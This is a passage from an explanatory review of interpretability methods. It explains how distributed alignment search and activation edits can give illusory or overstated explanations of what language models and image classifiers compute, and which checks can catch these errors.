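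Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to produce the desired answer, so it tends to find directions like these. In six small language models, editing along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than exchanging the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though exchanging the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect.

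In one example, a model reads a review that says "I cherished it" and has to call the film "great" or "terrible". Replacing the whole activation for the verb at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the review itself. Replacing only the part of that activation along a learned direction had 86% of the effect. When the researchers held the model's attention at its values from before the edit, this fell to 9%, so the edit had worked mainly by changing which words the model attended to.

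Having a larger effect than the whole activation does not prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues accepted a direction in the residual stream that had such an effect. But an explanation should not attribute the excess effect to the network.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to connect activations with the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers could also allow non-linear maps, since a network may not represent concepts along straight lines. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that doing so can make the test uninformative, because researchers can then align any algorithm with a network. Grant and colleagues describe this argument as relying on several assumptions, including that the non-linear map is sufficiently powerful.

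An example with four photographs shows how edits to a hidden layer can mislead. Suppose the layer has one unit, and the network outputs "car" whenever the unit's activation is above 0.5.

| Activation | Network's answer | In colour | Taken by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Building | No | No |
| 0.4 | Building | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Car | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | Car | Yes | No |

Someone proposes that the network checks whether the photograph is in colour and whether it shows daylight, then answers "car" if exactly one of these is true. The table can serve as the map. To give the first photograph the colour value of the fourth, one looks up "yes, no" in the table, finds 0.9 and puts that into the network, which answers "car" as the algorithm predicts. Every other exchange works too, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet the proposed algorithm is contained in the map, and the later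 layers only compare one number with 0.5 to produce the final answer.

In this example, each photograph must have a different activation so that the map can distinguish them, and every combination of variables must have an activation with the right answer. The map must also assign 0.1 and 0.6 to "not in colour" and 0.4 and 0.9 to "in colour", which no single cut-off on a linear scale can do.

Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out this example, but not every misleading alignment. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues sometimes found linear maps with higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suspected that the maps had learned part of the task. The illusory directions in GPT-2 and the excess effects in the six small models also came from linear methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at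 that location, but leave open how to build this into the theory.

For these four photographs, the colour-and-daylight algorithm gives the same answers as the network but reaches them by different steps, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it has only behavioural faithfulness. We can show that the steps differ only if we limit how they may correspond to activations, because every step appears to match when the table serves as the map.

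### Checks on an edit

Researchers can test for each of these failures. To check whether an edit stays within the observed range, they need to look at combinations of values as well as single ones. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the real activations nearest to the edited one and fitting a flat surface through them. The edited activation's offset from that surface is the divergent part of the edit. Researchers then add this part to many real activations, and if the outputs change, the shift is not harmless. The procedure is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in other contexts.

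DiDAE and SCALE partly avoid the problem by turning the edit into an image and running the classifier on that image. All the classifier's activations then come from an actual input, although the generator still receives an edited vector and may produce an adversarial image. Direct edits to language models lack this protection. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments in Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude multiplied feature values by up to 15.

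A comparison with random directions is easy to pass. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so almost any direction trained to change the answer will beat a random one. A fairer comparison repeats the whole search with arbitrary labels or on a network that cannot have learned the concept. Abid and colleagues' method passes a test of this kind, since it rarely identified the planted cue when the network had never learned it. Distributed alignment search does less well on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks that subtracts the score on arbitrary labels from the score on the real ones. For seven of nine model sizes, distributed alignment search did no better on the typical task than exchanging the whole activation.

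Testing an edit on new inputs shows whether it depends on particular names or phrases, but does not reliably expose an illusion, because a dormant pathway can generalise as well as a real one. Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction still worked on new names, objects and sentence patterns. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests with new sentence patterns for the two-name task, the learned direction had a larger effect than changing the whole input in all 13 cases. Comparing the edit with the whole activation is more informative here and takes only a few extra runs of the model.

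Finally, researchers should confirm that an edit changed the named concept and left others alone. DiDAE's verification step checks that the named concept changed but does not require the others to stay the same, which is how its "tracks" edits could remove the train. SCALE changes many features at once by design, so it does not meet the second condition. For language models, the RAVEL benchmark includes a score that rewards edits for changing one attribute, such as a city's language, without changing the others. Swapping the whole activation does badly on such a test because it transfers every attribute together. A swap can show how large an effect the network itself produces at a location, but not which concept is responsible.
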